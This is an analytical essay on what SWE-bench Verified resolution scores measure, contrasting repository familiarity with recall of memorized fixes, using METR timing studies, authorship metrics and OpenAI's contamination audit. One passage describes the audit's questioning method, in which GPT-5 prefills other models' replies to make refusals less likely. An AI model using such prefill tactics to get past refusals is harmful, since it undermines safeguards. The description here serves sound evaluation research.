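# Repository familiarity versus memorized fixes in interpreting issue-resolution scores

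## What does an issue-resolution score measure?

An issue-resolution benchmark gives an AI model a real bug report or feature request, along with the code of the software project it concerns. The model must change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known one, *SWE-bench*, from the public records of twelve open-source Python projects. SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of its tasks, came out in 2024 and long served as the standard measure of how well AI does software engineering. The main score is the resolution rate, the share of tasks in which the model's change passes all the tests.

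The benchmark's twelve projects are famous and include Django (a framework for building websites), sympy (a library for doing algebra by computer) and Sphinx (a documentation generator). Training data drawn from public code almost certainly includes these projects, and quite possibly the fixes the benchmark requires, which makes a high resolution rate hard to interpret.

### One task from start to finish

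Projects like these are hosted on GitHub, a website that stores a project's code (its repository) along with a record of every change. A user who finds a bug opens an issue, a public ticket describing the problem. A developer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can discuss and then merge into the project. Each recorded change is a commit, and anyone can reset the code to its state at a given commit.

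One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns `kernS`, a sympy function that turns text into a mathematical expression. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the issue, which is only a few lines long. A user called `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")`, and it crashed with an error because the function tried to read a variable named `kern` before assigning it a value.

The model gets this text and the whole of sympy at the base commit, the version just before the gold patch. The gold patch is the human-written change that originally resolved the issue. Codebases in SWE-bench average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, while the average gold patch edits 33 lines. Much of the work is therefore localization, finding the files and functions that must change. The user's report narrows that search considerably here, because its code imports `kernS` from a named module.

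Models now usually take the test as agents, working in steps with tools. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents one research group's test runs, describes a simple loop in which the model runs a command or makes an edit, receives the output, and takes its next step. The model has a command line and file-editing tools but no network access. On the `kernS` task, an agent would probably search for the function's name, open the file, run the user's example to reproduce the crash, find and edit the path through the function on which `kern` never gets a value, and run the example again. Its patch is the difference between its final code and the base commit.

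Scoring is a separate step. The evaluation software resets the project to the base commit, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail at the base commit and pass once the gold patch is in place. For this task the new test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`.
- Pass-to-pass tests worked before the fix and must still work after it, which guards against a repair that breaks something else.

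The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A task counts as resolved only if all its tests pass. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so each resolved task adds 0.2 percentage points to the resolution rate.

### Where the tasks come from

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 93,000 pull requests to the twelve projects. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. Then they installed each project as it stood at the time and ran the tests before and after the human fix, keeping a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also tried to drop tasks whose tests call a function that the fix introduces, because a solver can't guess an arbitrary name. This left 2,294 tasks.

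The benchmark's designers deliberately chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and have better tests. But people also copy, discuss and write about popular projects the most.

Many of the 2,294 tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen a random sample of 1,699. Three developers examined each task and graded how underspecified the issue text was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. One severe grade was enough to remove a task. The screening removed 68.3% of the sample, leaving roughly 540 tasks. OpenAI took 500 of those, including as many as possible of the ones that would take a developer more than an hour.

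According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the people who screened the benchmark's tasks estimated that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of them in under an hour. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

The selection also leans heavily on a few projects. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, give the counts for the three largest, which together supply 70% of SWE-bench Verified:

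| Project | Tasks in SWE-bench | Tasks in SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Django | 850 (37.1%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| sympy | 386 (16.8%) | 75 (15.0%) |
| Sphinx | 187 (8.2%) | 44 (8.8%) |
| Other nine projects | 871 (38.0%) | 150 (30.0%) |

About half of the score depends on Django issues. A model that improved by ten percentage points on Django issues alone would gain 4.6 points overall.

The best models now score close to the benchmark's maximum. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench, working from retrieved files without an agent's tools. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and six other models at 95% or more. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new releases.

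The 97% figure is slightly odd, because Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are invalid, mostly because the issue is unclear or the tests require something it never mentions. If that is about right, a solver with only the issue and the code should score between 90% and 95%. The true share of invalid tasks may be lower, since they deliberately judged strictly, and a solver could also guess correctly on an unclear issue. Still, scores this high are a reason to ask what else the models had to go on.

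### How a model may have met the project

A language model learns from a large body of text and code collected up to a date called its training cutoff. Contamination means that this training data included test problems or their answers. Developers seldom publish their training data in full, so outsiders mostly have to infer what it contains. The inference is easy for SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain consider it safe to assume that current models have trained on the code, its changes over time and even the issues, and they point to open datasets of GitHub issues and pull requests.

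A project leaves traces in many places, and each can teach a model something different.

| Public material | What it can teach about the project | What it can contain of a particular fix |
|---|---|---|
| Code snapshots | Layout, names, style | The corrected lines, in copies made after the fix |
| Version history | How the code came to be as it is | The gold patch, with its commit message |
| Issue and pull-request threads | Recurring bugs, maintainers' preferences | The bug report and the debate over the repair |
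| Documentation | Intended behaviour | The new behaviour, in later editions |
| Release notes | What changed in which version | A short summary, sometimes with new names |
| Questions and answers on public forums | Common mistakes and workarounds | A workaround close to the eventual fix |
| Copies of the benchmark | Very little | Issue text, gold patch and tests in one record |

The last row looks the most damning because Jimenez and colleagues released all their tasks in a single public file, and a model trained on it would have seen each question next to its answer. The first row may matter just as much. The maintainers merged every fix, so one copy of Django from 2024 contains the corrected code for nearly all 231 Django tasks, except where someone later rewrote it. Nothing in that copy marks the code as answers to a test, so a developer who removed every copy of SWE-bench from the training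 data would still leave it in.

The later history of each task matters here. It includes everything that became public about the project after the base commit, such as the fix, its tests, the release notes and all later versions of the code. For one Django task, django-14725, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue text does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) quotes GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task, in which the model wrote that such a parameter had perhaps arrived around Django 4.1 or 4.2. According to the release notes, it arrived in 4.1, which the model could not have learned from the code at the base commit.

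An agent with a command line could in principle also look up the human fix during the test, because the repository copies that Jimenez and colleagues made keep the full commit history, including commits made after the issue. Epoch AI therefore deletes all history after the original issue, and it also cuts off network access. These precautions stop a model from looking up the fix, but they don't stop it from using a fix it learned in training.

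Jimenez and colleagues, who built SWE-bench, proposed to keep adding tasks that postdate each new model's training. OpenAI warned when it released SWE-bench Verified that models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated. But the 500 tasks in Verified have stayed the same, so they have had longer to appear in each new model's training data.

### Why a pass does not reveal its source

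Consider the `kernS` task again, and suppose that a model passes it.

The model may have resolved the issue through general programming skill. The error message includes the variable's name, the user's example reproduces the crash, and a good Python programmer who had never heard of sympy could trace the fault from there.

Or the model may have used repository familiarity, which is knowledge of a project's structure, names, conventions and history that would help with any issue in it. Such a model would already know what `kernS` is for, where sympy keeps its string-handling code and how to run the relevant tests. It would make fewer wrong turns, and on a harder issue that could determine whether it finishes at all.

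The model may instead have relied on fix recall, which means reproducing from training all or part of the change that resolved this issue. It would then not need to diagnose the problem. It could write the corrected lines without running anything, or perform the steps of an investigation whose result it already had.

Fixes that combine recall and problem-solving are probably common. A model might remember which function the maintainers changed and work out the change itself, or it might find the place by searching and then complete the code as it appears in later versions of sympy.

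The tests treat all of these alike because they check only how the final code behaves. Comparing the patch with the gold patch is of limited help. Brand and Denain report that the quickest fixes in SWE-bench Verified change five lines on average. Two competent people repairing the same five lines will often write nearly the same code.

It helps to put the problem in terms of three resolution rates for one model. Let $R_0$ be the rate it would reach if its training data had held nothing about the twelve projects. Let $R_1$ be the rate if the data had held everything public up to each task's base commit and nothing from the later history. And let $R_2$ be the rate with the training data as they actually are. Then

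$$R_2 = R_0 + (R_1 - R_0) + (R_2 - R_1),$$

where the first bracket is what familiarity with the project's past adds and the second is what the later history adds. Fix recall belongs in the second bracket, though it need not fill it: knowing that `edit_only` exists in Django 4.1 is something less than remembering the patch. Either bracket could even be negative, for instance if a model confuses an old version of the code with a newer one.

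A leaderboard reports only $R_2$, so it would not distinguish between three hypothetical models that all score 90%. Model A has $R_0$ = 85% and $R_1$ = 88%, so familiarity with the projects adds little to its score. Model B has 50% and 60%, so a third of its score comes from the later history. Model C has 50% and 88%, so it does much better on code it knows than on unfamiliar code. A company with a private codebase could use A effectively from the first day. C might also work well once it had some way to learn the codebase. B would perform far below its published score in either case.

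Measuring $R_0$ and $R_1$ directly would require retraining the same model on different data. $R_1$ would need a separate training run for each task, because each task has its own base commit and therefore its own data cutoff. Doing this 500 times with a frontier model is impractical, so researchers have to estimate the two brackets indirectly. They can withhold the code, use newer issues or less familiar projects, disguise a project the model knows, or teach a model a project without its fixes. The question is how much of a high resolution rate each bracket explains, and how much independent software engineering ability can be credited to the model after accounting for both.

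## How much does knowing a codebase help a human developer?

One could argue that a model's familiarity with Django belongs in its score. Employers value human developers who know the codebase, so a model that fixes Django bugs faster or better because it knows Django has an advantage at the job. The strength of this argument depends on how much knowing a codebase helps human developers. There is less direct evidence on that than one might expect, and the most quoted figure comes from a handful of bugs.

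### Maintainers and outsiders on the same issues

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures AI ability by how long the same tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected hundreds of human timings, mostly on self-contained tasks that require little background. As a check on more realistic work, they also took five recent issues from one of METR's internal repositories, splitting one in two because it described two separate jobs. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, then gave issues to outside contractors who didn't know the code. METR's contractors are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average.

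Both groups have recorded times for four of the tasks. Maintainers graded each solution as they would a pull request. A grade of 1 means they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 means it had small blemishes, and 0.25 means it needed changes before they could merge it.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting step crashes on a missing path | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
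| Statistical procedure leaves out a weighting | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Second half of the split issue (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Simple comments needed in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. In total, the maintainers needed 35 minutes and the contractors 356, about ten times as much. Each task has one contractor timing, and the paper does not state how many people were involved.

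The obvious explanation is onboarding. The maintainers had learned the codebase over months of earlier work, which their five minutes don't include, while the contractors had to learn it during the timed task. Kwa and colleagues similarly note that junior engineers at ordinary companies often need weeks before they contribute anything of economic value.

If onboarding is the main cause of the gap, describing it as a multiplier is misleading. The differences in the table vary much less than the ratios. On every task with times for both, the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, whether it was a 5-minute job or a 20-minute one. That looks like a fixed onboarding time of somewhat over an hour, which would hardly matter on a task that takes a maintainer a full day. A contractor who stayed for a second issue would presumably need less of it. Four tasks can't establish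 this. The one long task in the set, which took a maintainer 235 minutes, has no contractor time, and a harder task might well require deeper knowledge that takes longer to acquire.

A second small check in the same paper supports the same conclusion. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified had sorted its tasks by how long they thought a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the codebase. Kwa and colleagues gave six of these tasks to their contractors. Four were labeled "under 15 minutes", but they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only one met the estimate. The other two were labeled "1 to 4 hours", and both took between two and three hours, within the estimate. Because the labels are for engineers who have already spent time with the code, the usual description of SWE-bench Verified as a set of tasks that mostly take an engineer less than an hour also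 assumes some familiarity with the project.

It is harder to tell how much of a newcomer's extra time goes to learning the repository itself. Some of it goes to reading instructions or working out how to submit. On METR's other tasks, contractors who needed 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of that time on these steps. That is about eleven minutes at most, a small part of a gap of more than an hour. Differences in general knowledge probably explain more. The contractors' questions included what DVC is (a tool for managing data and the steps that process it) and what bootstrapping is (a way to estimate uncertainty by resampling data). A newcomer who had used both elsewhere would have started well ahead. METR's maintainers may also be faster than its contractors at this kind of work, or may have written some of the issues with a fix already in mind.

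The general-knowledge part of the gap matters for the comparison with AI. Kwa and colleagues ran three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, on the same issues. None could have been trained on the fixes. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The models failed all of about 30 attempts at adding comments to ten files, which a maintainer did in five minutes. Yet they had no trouble with the questions that held up the contractors. They handled the tools and techniques well but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. Current models are far stronger, so those failures are out of date. But any model trained on a large body of public text will already have most of the general knowledge that a human newcomer may lack, so familiarity with the particular repository has less to add. The tenfold gap between humans therefore probably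 overstates how much familiarity helps a model.

### What experienced developers know

Timings show that familiarity is valuable, but not what it consists of. A METR experiment designed for another purpose is more helpful on that question. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 real issues in their own projects. The developers knew their code very well. On average, they had spent five years on the project and made 1,500 commits to it. The trial randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each issue, and the developers took 19% longer when they could use the tools of early 2025.

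For the later issues in the trial, the developers also rated in advance how much experience they had with that type of task and how far they could complete it from memory. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they had more experience and less need to look things up. This is consistent with an assistant mainly supplying knowledge that the developer lacks. One participant, working with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer commits code) for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. Another said that no agent could beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code.

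Becker and colleagues call this evidence moderate and warn that the trial was too small for firm comparisons between subgroups. The ratings also concern the type of task. Every participant knew the repository well, so the trial can't compare them with developers new to it. It provides some evidence about the value of familiarity, but only among developers who already have a lot of it.

The slowdown is out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI cut completion time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because 30% to 50%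 of the developers said they were holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models materially speed up experienced developers. These results compare groups of developers, so they don't settle whether AI still helps less on familiar work. If anything, the returning developers, who came from large and mature projects, seem to have gained more than the recruits, whose projects were more varied and often smaller or newer. But the recruits' interval lies entirely within that of the returning developers, so the difference may be due to chance.

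The participants' comments from the first trial have held up better than its headline result because they describe what a maintainer knows. One participant complained that AI behaved like a new contributor and chose the wrong places to edit. Knowing where things are is the most obvious part of familiarity, and it corresponds directly to localization.

Another developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. The developers knew what data would pass through that code, but the model didn't have this kind of background, and they found it very hard to put into a prompt. Knowing why the line was there also meant knowing what would break without it. A newcomer who removed the line to tidy the code would learn its purpose only after someone reported a bug.

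Developers also learn what their reviewers will accept. Large projects have their own standards for tests, documentation and formatting. METR's *Research Update* found that early-2025 agents often failed to meet such standards even when their code worked.

Some of these kinds of knowledge help more than others on an issue-resolution benchmark. Knowing where to look saves time on nearly every task, and knowing what a change is likely to break helps with the pass-to-pass tests. Knowing the reviewers' taste barely helps, because no reviewer looks at the patch, except when a hidden test requires a name or message that the maintainers chose. The benchmark therefore rewards a somewhat different kind of familiarity from the kind that makes a maintainer valuable.

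Maintainers also don't know everything about their own repositories. The repositories in the trial averaged 1.1 million lines, and one participant learned from an AI tool about a test function in their own project.

### Putting a number on familiarity

Software researchers have tried for years to work out from a project's records who knows which code, usually for practical reasons. In *Degree-of-Knowledge*, Fritz, Ou and Murphy (2009) wanted to help developers on large teams, who receive thousands of changes to their code every day and can't examine them all. Fritz, Ou and colleagues (2010) turned the idea into a model that computes a number for each developer and each piece of code. It combines authorship (who created and changed the code) with interaction (how the developer has worked with it recently). In their tests, the model could find experts better than an existing method.

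The authorship half has a simple formula, which *Assessing Code Authorship* (2017) applied to the files of the Linux kernel:

$$\text{DOA} = 3.293 + 1.098\,\text{FA} + 0.164\,\text{DL} - 0.321\,\ln(1 + \text{AC})$$

DOA stands for degree of authorship. FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number of changes by everybody else. Creating a file raises the score as much as nearly seven later changes. Other people's changes lower the score, but each additional one lowers it less because of the logarithm.

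Suppose a file has had 40 changes. Ana created it and made 10 of them, Ben made 20, Chloe made one, and other people made the remaining nine. Then

- Ana: $3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 \times 10 - 0.321 \ln 31 \approx 4.93$
- Ben: $3.293 + 0 + 0.164 \times 20 - 0.321 \ln 21 \approx 5.60$
- Chloe: $3.293 + 0 + 0.164 \times 1 - 0.321 \ln 40 \approx 2.27$

A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score. Ben has the highest score and counts as an author, so a project manager would ask him first about a bug in this file. Ana also counts, with 88% of Ben's score, but Chloe has only 41% and doesn't.

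The numbers are plausible but crude. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors (2016)* used the authorship score to estimate how many people a project could lose before it was in serious trouble, and asked developers whether the results looked right. Developers of 49 systems (84% of the valid answers) agreed at least partly. Six objected that the score keeps crediting a file's creator long after that person has moved on. One developer of the Clojure programming language wrote that with old enough code, "even the original author will have to approach it with essentially fresh eyes".

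In *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018) studied how developers forget code. They surveyed developers from ten open-source projects, including sympy and astropy, which also supply tasks to SWE-bench, and kept 60 usable answers. Each developer picked a file they had worked on and, without opening it, rated how well they still knew its purpose, its use across the project and its structure. The researchers compared these ratings with commit records and found that developers who had edited a file repeatedly, or had written a larger share of its current code, reported knowing it better. Tracking other people's changes made no measurable difference, which suggests that people learn code mainly by working on it.

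Krüger and colleagues also tested a classic curve from the psychology of memory,

$$R = e^{-t/s},$$

in which $R$ is the share of knowledge that remains after $t$ days and $s$ is the strength of the memory. With a strength of 100 days, to pick a round number, half would be gone after 69 days and less than 3% would remain after a year. The curve fitted the answers reasonably well for developers who had not refreshed their memory by returning to the file, and poorly otherwise. All of this depends on people judging their own knowledge, although the researchers did drop anyone who was far off about the file's length or the date of their last edit.

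None of these measures applies to a language model. A model has never made a commit to Django, so its authorship score would be meaningless, and it learned the code by reading, which barely shows up in the human data. The measures are also becoming less reliable for people, because a developer can now commit code that an AI wrote. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models (2025)* examines this problem.

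### Is a model like a maintainer?

The argument for counting familiarity as skill uses the example of a maintainer who opens a new bug report and immediately knows where to look. The example is fair, and METR's timings suggest that the advantage is large, at least on short tasks. But this maintainer knows the repository only up to the base commit and can't remember a fix that nobody has written yet, so the maintainer's performance corresponds to $R_1$, the resolution rate without any later history.

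SWE-bench Verified puts a model in a different position, because the projects merged the fixes long ago. The human equivalent would be to give a Django maintainer in 2026 the code as it stood in 2019 and ask for a fix that Django has included ever since. The maintainer may have written or reviewed the original patch, and even one who did neither has spent years working with the fixed code. On the `edit_only` task, for instance, they might supply the right parameter name because Django has had it for years. They would probably do very well, but nobody would use the result to predict how quickly they could fix a new bug.

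Developers forget code, so having seen a fix before helps them less than it might seem. If Krüger and colleagues are even roughly right, a developer who touched a file once in 2019 has forgotten nearly all the detail and would have to work out the repair again. That would be real debugging and would deserve credit, as would a repair by a model that had seen the fix but retained nothing useful of it. But there is no reason to expect a model to forget at the same rate as a person, so how much it retains has to be tested on the model itself.

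The analogy is also weaker than it looks because the human evidence is about time. The maintainers could have merged three of the four contractor solutions that METR timed, but the work took much longer. Time doesn't affect a resolution rate as long as the agent stays within its limits, and an agent can search and read through a codebase far faster than a contractor can. What takes a person an hour to learn might take a model a few minutes of searching, with no effect on whether it passes. Or the model might never find the unwritten reason behind some odd line of code, however long it reads. The human timings don't show which of these is more common, so we can't use them to estimate $R_1 - R_0$, the part of the score that familiarity adds.

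Five years and 1,500 commits on Django are good evidence that a developer can learn a large codebase, because the developer once knew nothing about Django and learned it by working on it. On the first day of a new job with a completely different codebase, the developer would be as lost as METR's contractors were, but the employer would have good reason to expect them to catch up. A model's knowledge of Django came from training on an enormous amount of public text, in which Django is unusually well represented, so it shows what the training data contained. Learning a private codebase during a task, from the code and whatever documents the user provides, is a separate ability, and a model with excellent knowledge of Django could be mediocre at it.

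Whether familiarity should count depends on who is using the score. For the Django project, a model that knows Django is more useful, just as an experienced maintainer is, so it makes no sense to subtract that knowledge from the score. Someone who wants to know how the model will do on code it has never seen should subtract it or, better, test the model on such code. Points earned by remembering a fix are useful to neither of them, because the bugs they need to fix are still open.

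## Where does knowing a project end and recalling a fix begin?

Removing remembered fixes from a score requires separating them from ordinary knowledge of the project. One way is by date, counting a model's knowledge as fair if it was public at the base commit. Another is by transfer, counting knowledge as repository familiarity if it would help equally with an issue in the same project whose fix was never public.

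The two criteria usually agree. Knowing where Django keeps its login code is fair by date and would help with any login bug, while a memorized gold patch fails both. They disagree if a model learned how a Django feature works from a 2023 tutorial and the feature worked the same way in 2019. That knowledge would help with any issue involving the feature, but by date the model shouldn't use it on a 2019 issue. The criteria also disagree when someone publishes a working fix years before the maintainers accept one, because the fix is fair by date but useless for any other bug. At least one task in SWE-bench Verified has this kind of history.

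It is possible to state the transfer criterion exactly. Take some piece of knowledge $k$, and let $\Delta_k(i)$ be the number of percentage points by which it raises a model's chance of resolving issue $i$. Let $t$ be the test issue and $u$ a comparable issue whose fix nobody has published. Then

$$\text{recall}_k = \Delta_k(t) - \Delta_k(u),$$

and the rest of the benefit, $\Delta_k(u)$, is familiarity. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on each of two login bugs, and that knowing the layout of the login code raises both chances to 85%. The difference is zero, so all of the benefit is familiarity. Now suppose instead that the model knows today's login code by heart, which raises its chance to 98% on the test issue and 86% on the other bug. Of the 18 points it gains on the test issue, 6 are familiarity and 12 are recall.

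The example shows that a single memory can be partly familiarity with the project and partly recall of the fix. Nobody can measure how much of each a single memory contains in a real model, and the answer depends on which other bug is used for comparison. Knowing the login code doesn't help with a database bug, so the comparison has to be another login bug.

### Every later version contains the answer

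A model trained on a newer version of Django can produce the fix for a 2019 issue without having seen the patch, the issue or any copy of the benchmark. One test issue is a request for Django's login function to stop early when it has no username, and the Django 5.0 source code includes the two lines that do this. Another is a request for a stricter rule about which characters a username may contain, and Django 4.2 has the corrected rule. The Django 4.1 release notes reveal the `edit_only` parameter from django-14725.

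Language models learn largely by predicting the next piece of a text from the text before it. In every copy of the login function made since the fix, the early stop comes right after the line that looks up the username. A model trained on many of these copies will tend to write the early stop after that line, even if its training data included no report of the bug. Given the 2019 file, it may treat the missing lines as an omission.

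Using knowledge of Django's current login function is unfair if we judge by date, because the function includes two lines that were added to fix the issue. The verdict is mixed if we judge by whether the knowledge transfers to other bugs, because a model trained on that function has also learned how Django's login works, which would help with next month's login bug. A developer preparing training data can't remove the two lines and keep the rest without editing every copy of the file.

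A model that remembers how a later version of a project works could rebuild the same behavior with different code, so comparing patches can't rule out recall. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark whose tasks include refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), compares successful agents' patches with the human ones. The similarity scores for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are 0.16 or lower, where an identical patch would presumably score 1. This is decent evidence against copying, but *SWE Atlas* acknowledges that it doesn't prove the absence of memorization.

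According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks for tasks that showed signs of memorization, and excluded them from the headline scores it reported for Opus 4.7. The number of tasks removed by such a screen depends on whether it covers only remembered patches or also knowledge of later versions.

### How OpenAI looked for memorized fixes

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that tested directly for recall. GPT-5 questioned three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI deliberately chose models that don't reason at length before answering, and it acknowledges that they probably differ in capability.

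For each task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, the issue text, the gold patch and the tests. It then had up to 15 turns to get information about the task from the other model. It could rewrite the instructions, change its line of questioning, or write the first words of the other model's reply, which makes a refusal less likely. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the other model had revealed, from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 adjusted its approach.

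GPT-5 had the answers when it questioned the models, so it could have revealed them by accident. A second judge therefore checked every strong case for such leaks, and OpenAI staff then reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

All three models could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the issue text for some tasks. OpenAI concludes that each had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It doesn't report how many tasks produced strong evidence of this, so the audit can't be used to estimate how much of the benchmark the models remember. The audit also doesn't compare success rates on tasks the models remembered and tasks they didn't.

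The procedure also measures what a determined questioner can extract from a model in 15 attempts, which may differ from what the model uses during the test. An agent taking the test has the full issue and repository, which might trigger recall that no question could, or make recall unnecessary.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more controlled form of questioning. Human experts split each issue into pieces, ordered from broad to specific, and reveal them one round at a time. The model starts with the task's ID and a few of the pieces, and never sees the code, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts check whether its answer contains task details that the prompt hasn't yet supplied, then decide whether to reveal more or ask for firmer evidence of recall. This makes it easier to tell how much of the answer came from the model rather than the prompt, but it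 takes a lot of expert time.

One reason to trust OpenAI's procedure is that it didn't find equally strong evidence everywhere. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI published one example of strong contamination for each of three models. Each example shows that the model had seen the project or the task before. The examples are less informative about the model's score, because the issue gives a model taking the real test almost all of the same information.

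| Task and model | What the prompt gave away | What the model produced | What the issue text already contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451, GPT-5.2 | Task ID and half the issue's title | The new check, in the wrong place | The same check, word for word |
| astropy-13236, Claude Opus 4.5 | Task ID and a description of the change | Lines that the fix deletes | The same lines |
| django-11099, Gemini 3 Flash | Task ID only | The new username rule, with line numbers | A nearly identical rule |

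For django-11451, GPT-5 proposed a "memory game" and gave GPT-5.2 the end of the issue's title, about avoiding a database query when the username is `None` (Python's word for an empty value). GPT-5.2 completed the title, named the right file and function, and wrote a patch containing the check `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but although the check is worded the same, it is in a different position, which matters.

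The function in question, `authenticate`, checks a person's login details. With the real fix it works in this order:

1. If the caller gave no `username`, look among the other arguments for whatever this site uses to identify people.
2. If there is still no username, or no password, stop. This is the new check.
3. Look for the user in the database.

In GPT-5.2's patch, the check comes before step 1. Some sites identify people by email address, so their code may call the function with an `email` and a `password` but no `username`. The real function finds the email address in step 1 and continues. GPT-5.2's version stops before that step, so the login fails even if the password is right. Django 4.2's tests, in Debian's copy of *test_auth_backends.py*, include such a login, and GPT-5.2's version would fail that test. The patch also shows a neighboring line that isn't in that part of the real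 file, so software that applies patches automatically would probably reject it.

*MPC-Patch-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of fixes to software that lets several parties compute a joint result without sharing their data. The paper argues that a memorized patch is not enough to pass, because the fix must fit the exact state of the code at the base commit, so the model still has to understand the fault. GPT-5.2's misplaced check illustrates this. But an agent can read the file as it works, and finding where two remembered lines belong is much easier than diagnosing the fault.

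*MPC-Patch-Bench* also reports that between 11% and 40% of working patches failed a security check that copies of the gold patches would have passed. The patches that failed therefore can't be exact copies, but the check provides little evidence about the others.

For the login task, a model hardly needs to remember the fix, because the issue text contains both the fix and its location. Augustin (2019), in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reported the problem, proposed the same check, and marked the right place for it with a comment after the username lookup.

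GPT-5.2 had only half the title, which doesn't mention passwords, so its answer suggests memorization. The source could have been the issue, the patch, a later version of Django or somebody else's code. For example, Tom, in *A response to: Django: How to Log Users In With Their Email*, shares a login function that opens with nearly the same check, and the first line is the right place for it in that function.

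Issues that contain their own fix are common. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual screening by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that 32.67% of successful patches had a solution in the issue text or its comments. Such issues also complicate the paper's own method, which treats identical answers in separate sessions as a sign of memorization. On the login task, a model with no Django in its training data would probably give the same answer every time because the issue contains it.

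The Astropy example is the weakest evidence of fix recall. Astropy is a library for astronomers, and the task concerns code that automatically converts certain arrays when a user adds them to a table. GPT-5 described the change and asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the file, the function, a comment and the code beneath it. Claude got all of it right, including the wording of the comment.

The gold patch deletes the lines that automatically convert a structured column into NdarrayMixin. Those lines were in the repository at the base commit, where any agent could read them, and in every earlier copy that contained the conversion. Knowing them is therefore fair if the test is whether the knowledge predates the fix. The issue also quotes them, as Lightrun's copy of *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin* shows.

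The issue leaves only the timing of the removal open. It proposes adding a warning first and removing the code in a later release, whereas the gold patch removes the code immediately. A memory of the fix would include the immediate removal, but Claude wrote only that the pull request "removed/changed" the lines, after GPT-5 had already said that the change stopped the conversion.

Gemini 3 Flash provides the best evidence of recall. Given only the ID django-11099, it produced the subject of the issue, the correct file, the new rule for valid usernames and the right line numbers for both edits. The rule is a regular expression, a pattern that a text must match. The old pattern ended in `$`, which in Python also accepts a line break at the end of the text. The fix replaced it with `\Z`, which doesn't.

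The issue text suggests almost the same thing. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse recommended replacing both anchors, giving `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`. A developer working on the fix then found that `\A` and the original `^` behaved identically here and went back to `^`, so the merged pattern is `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`.

This small difference helps to identify the source. Gemini gave the merged pattern even in text presented as a quote from the issue, so it had probably learned the pattern from the patch or a later Django. The line numbers suggest it was the patch, since an ordinary copy of the file doesn't contain them. This is fix recall by either criterion. But Grosse's pattern works just as well, and a model with no memory of Django could copy it from the issue and should pass. Recall therefore adds almost nothing to the score on this task, even though the task provides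 the clearest case of recall that OpenAI published.

### When the tests require something the issue leaves out

Recall matters much more when the issue doesn't contain enough information to pass the tests, as in the task pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user asked for the diagrams to take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name.

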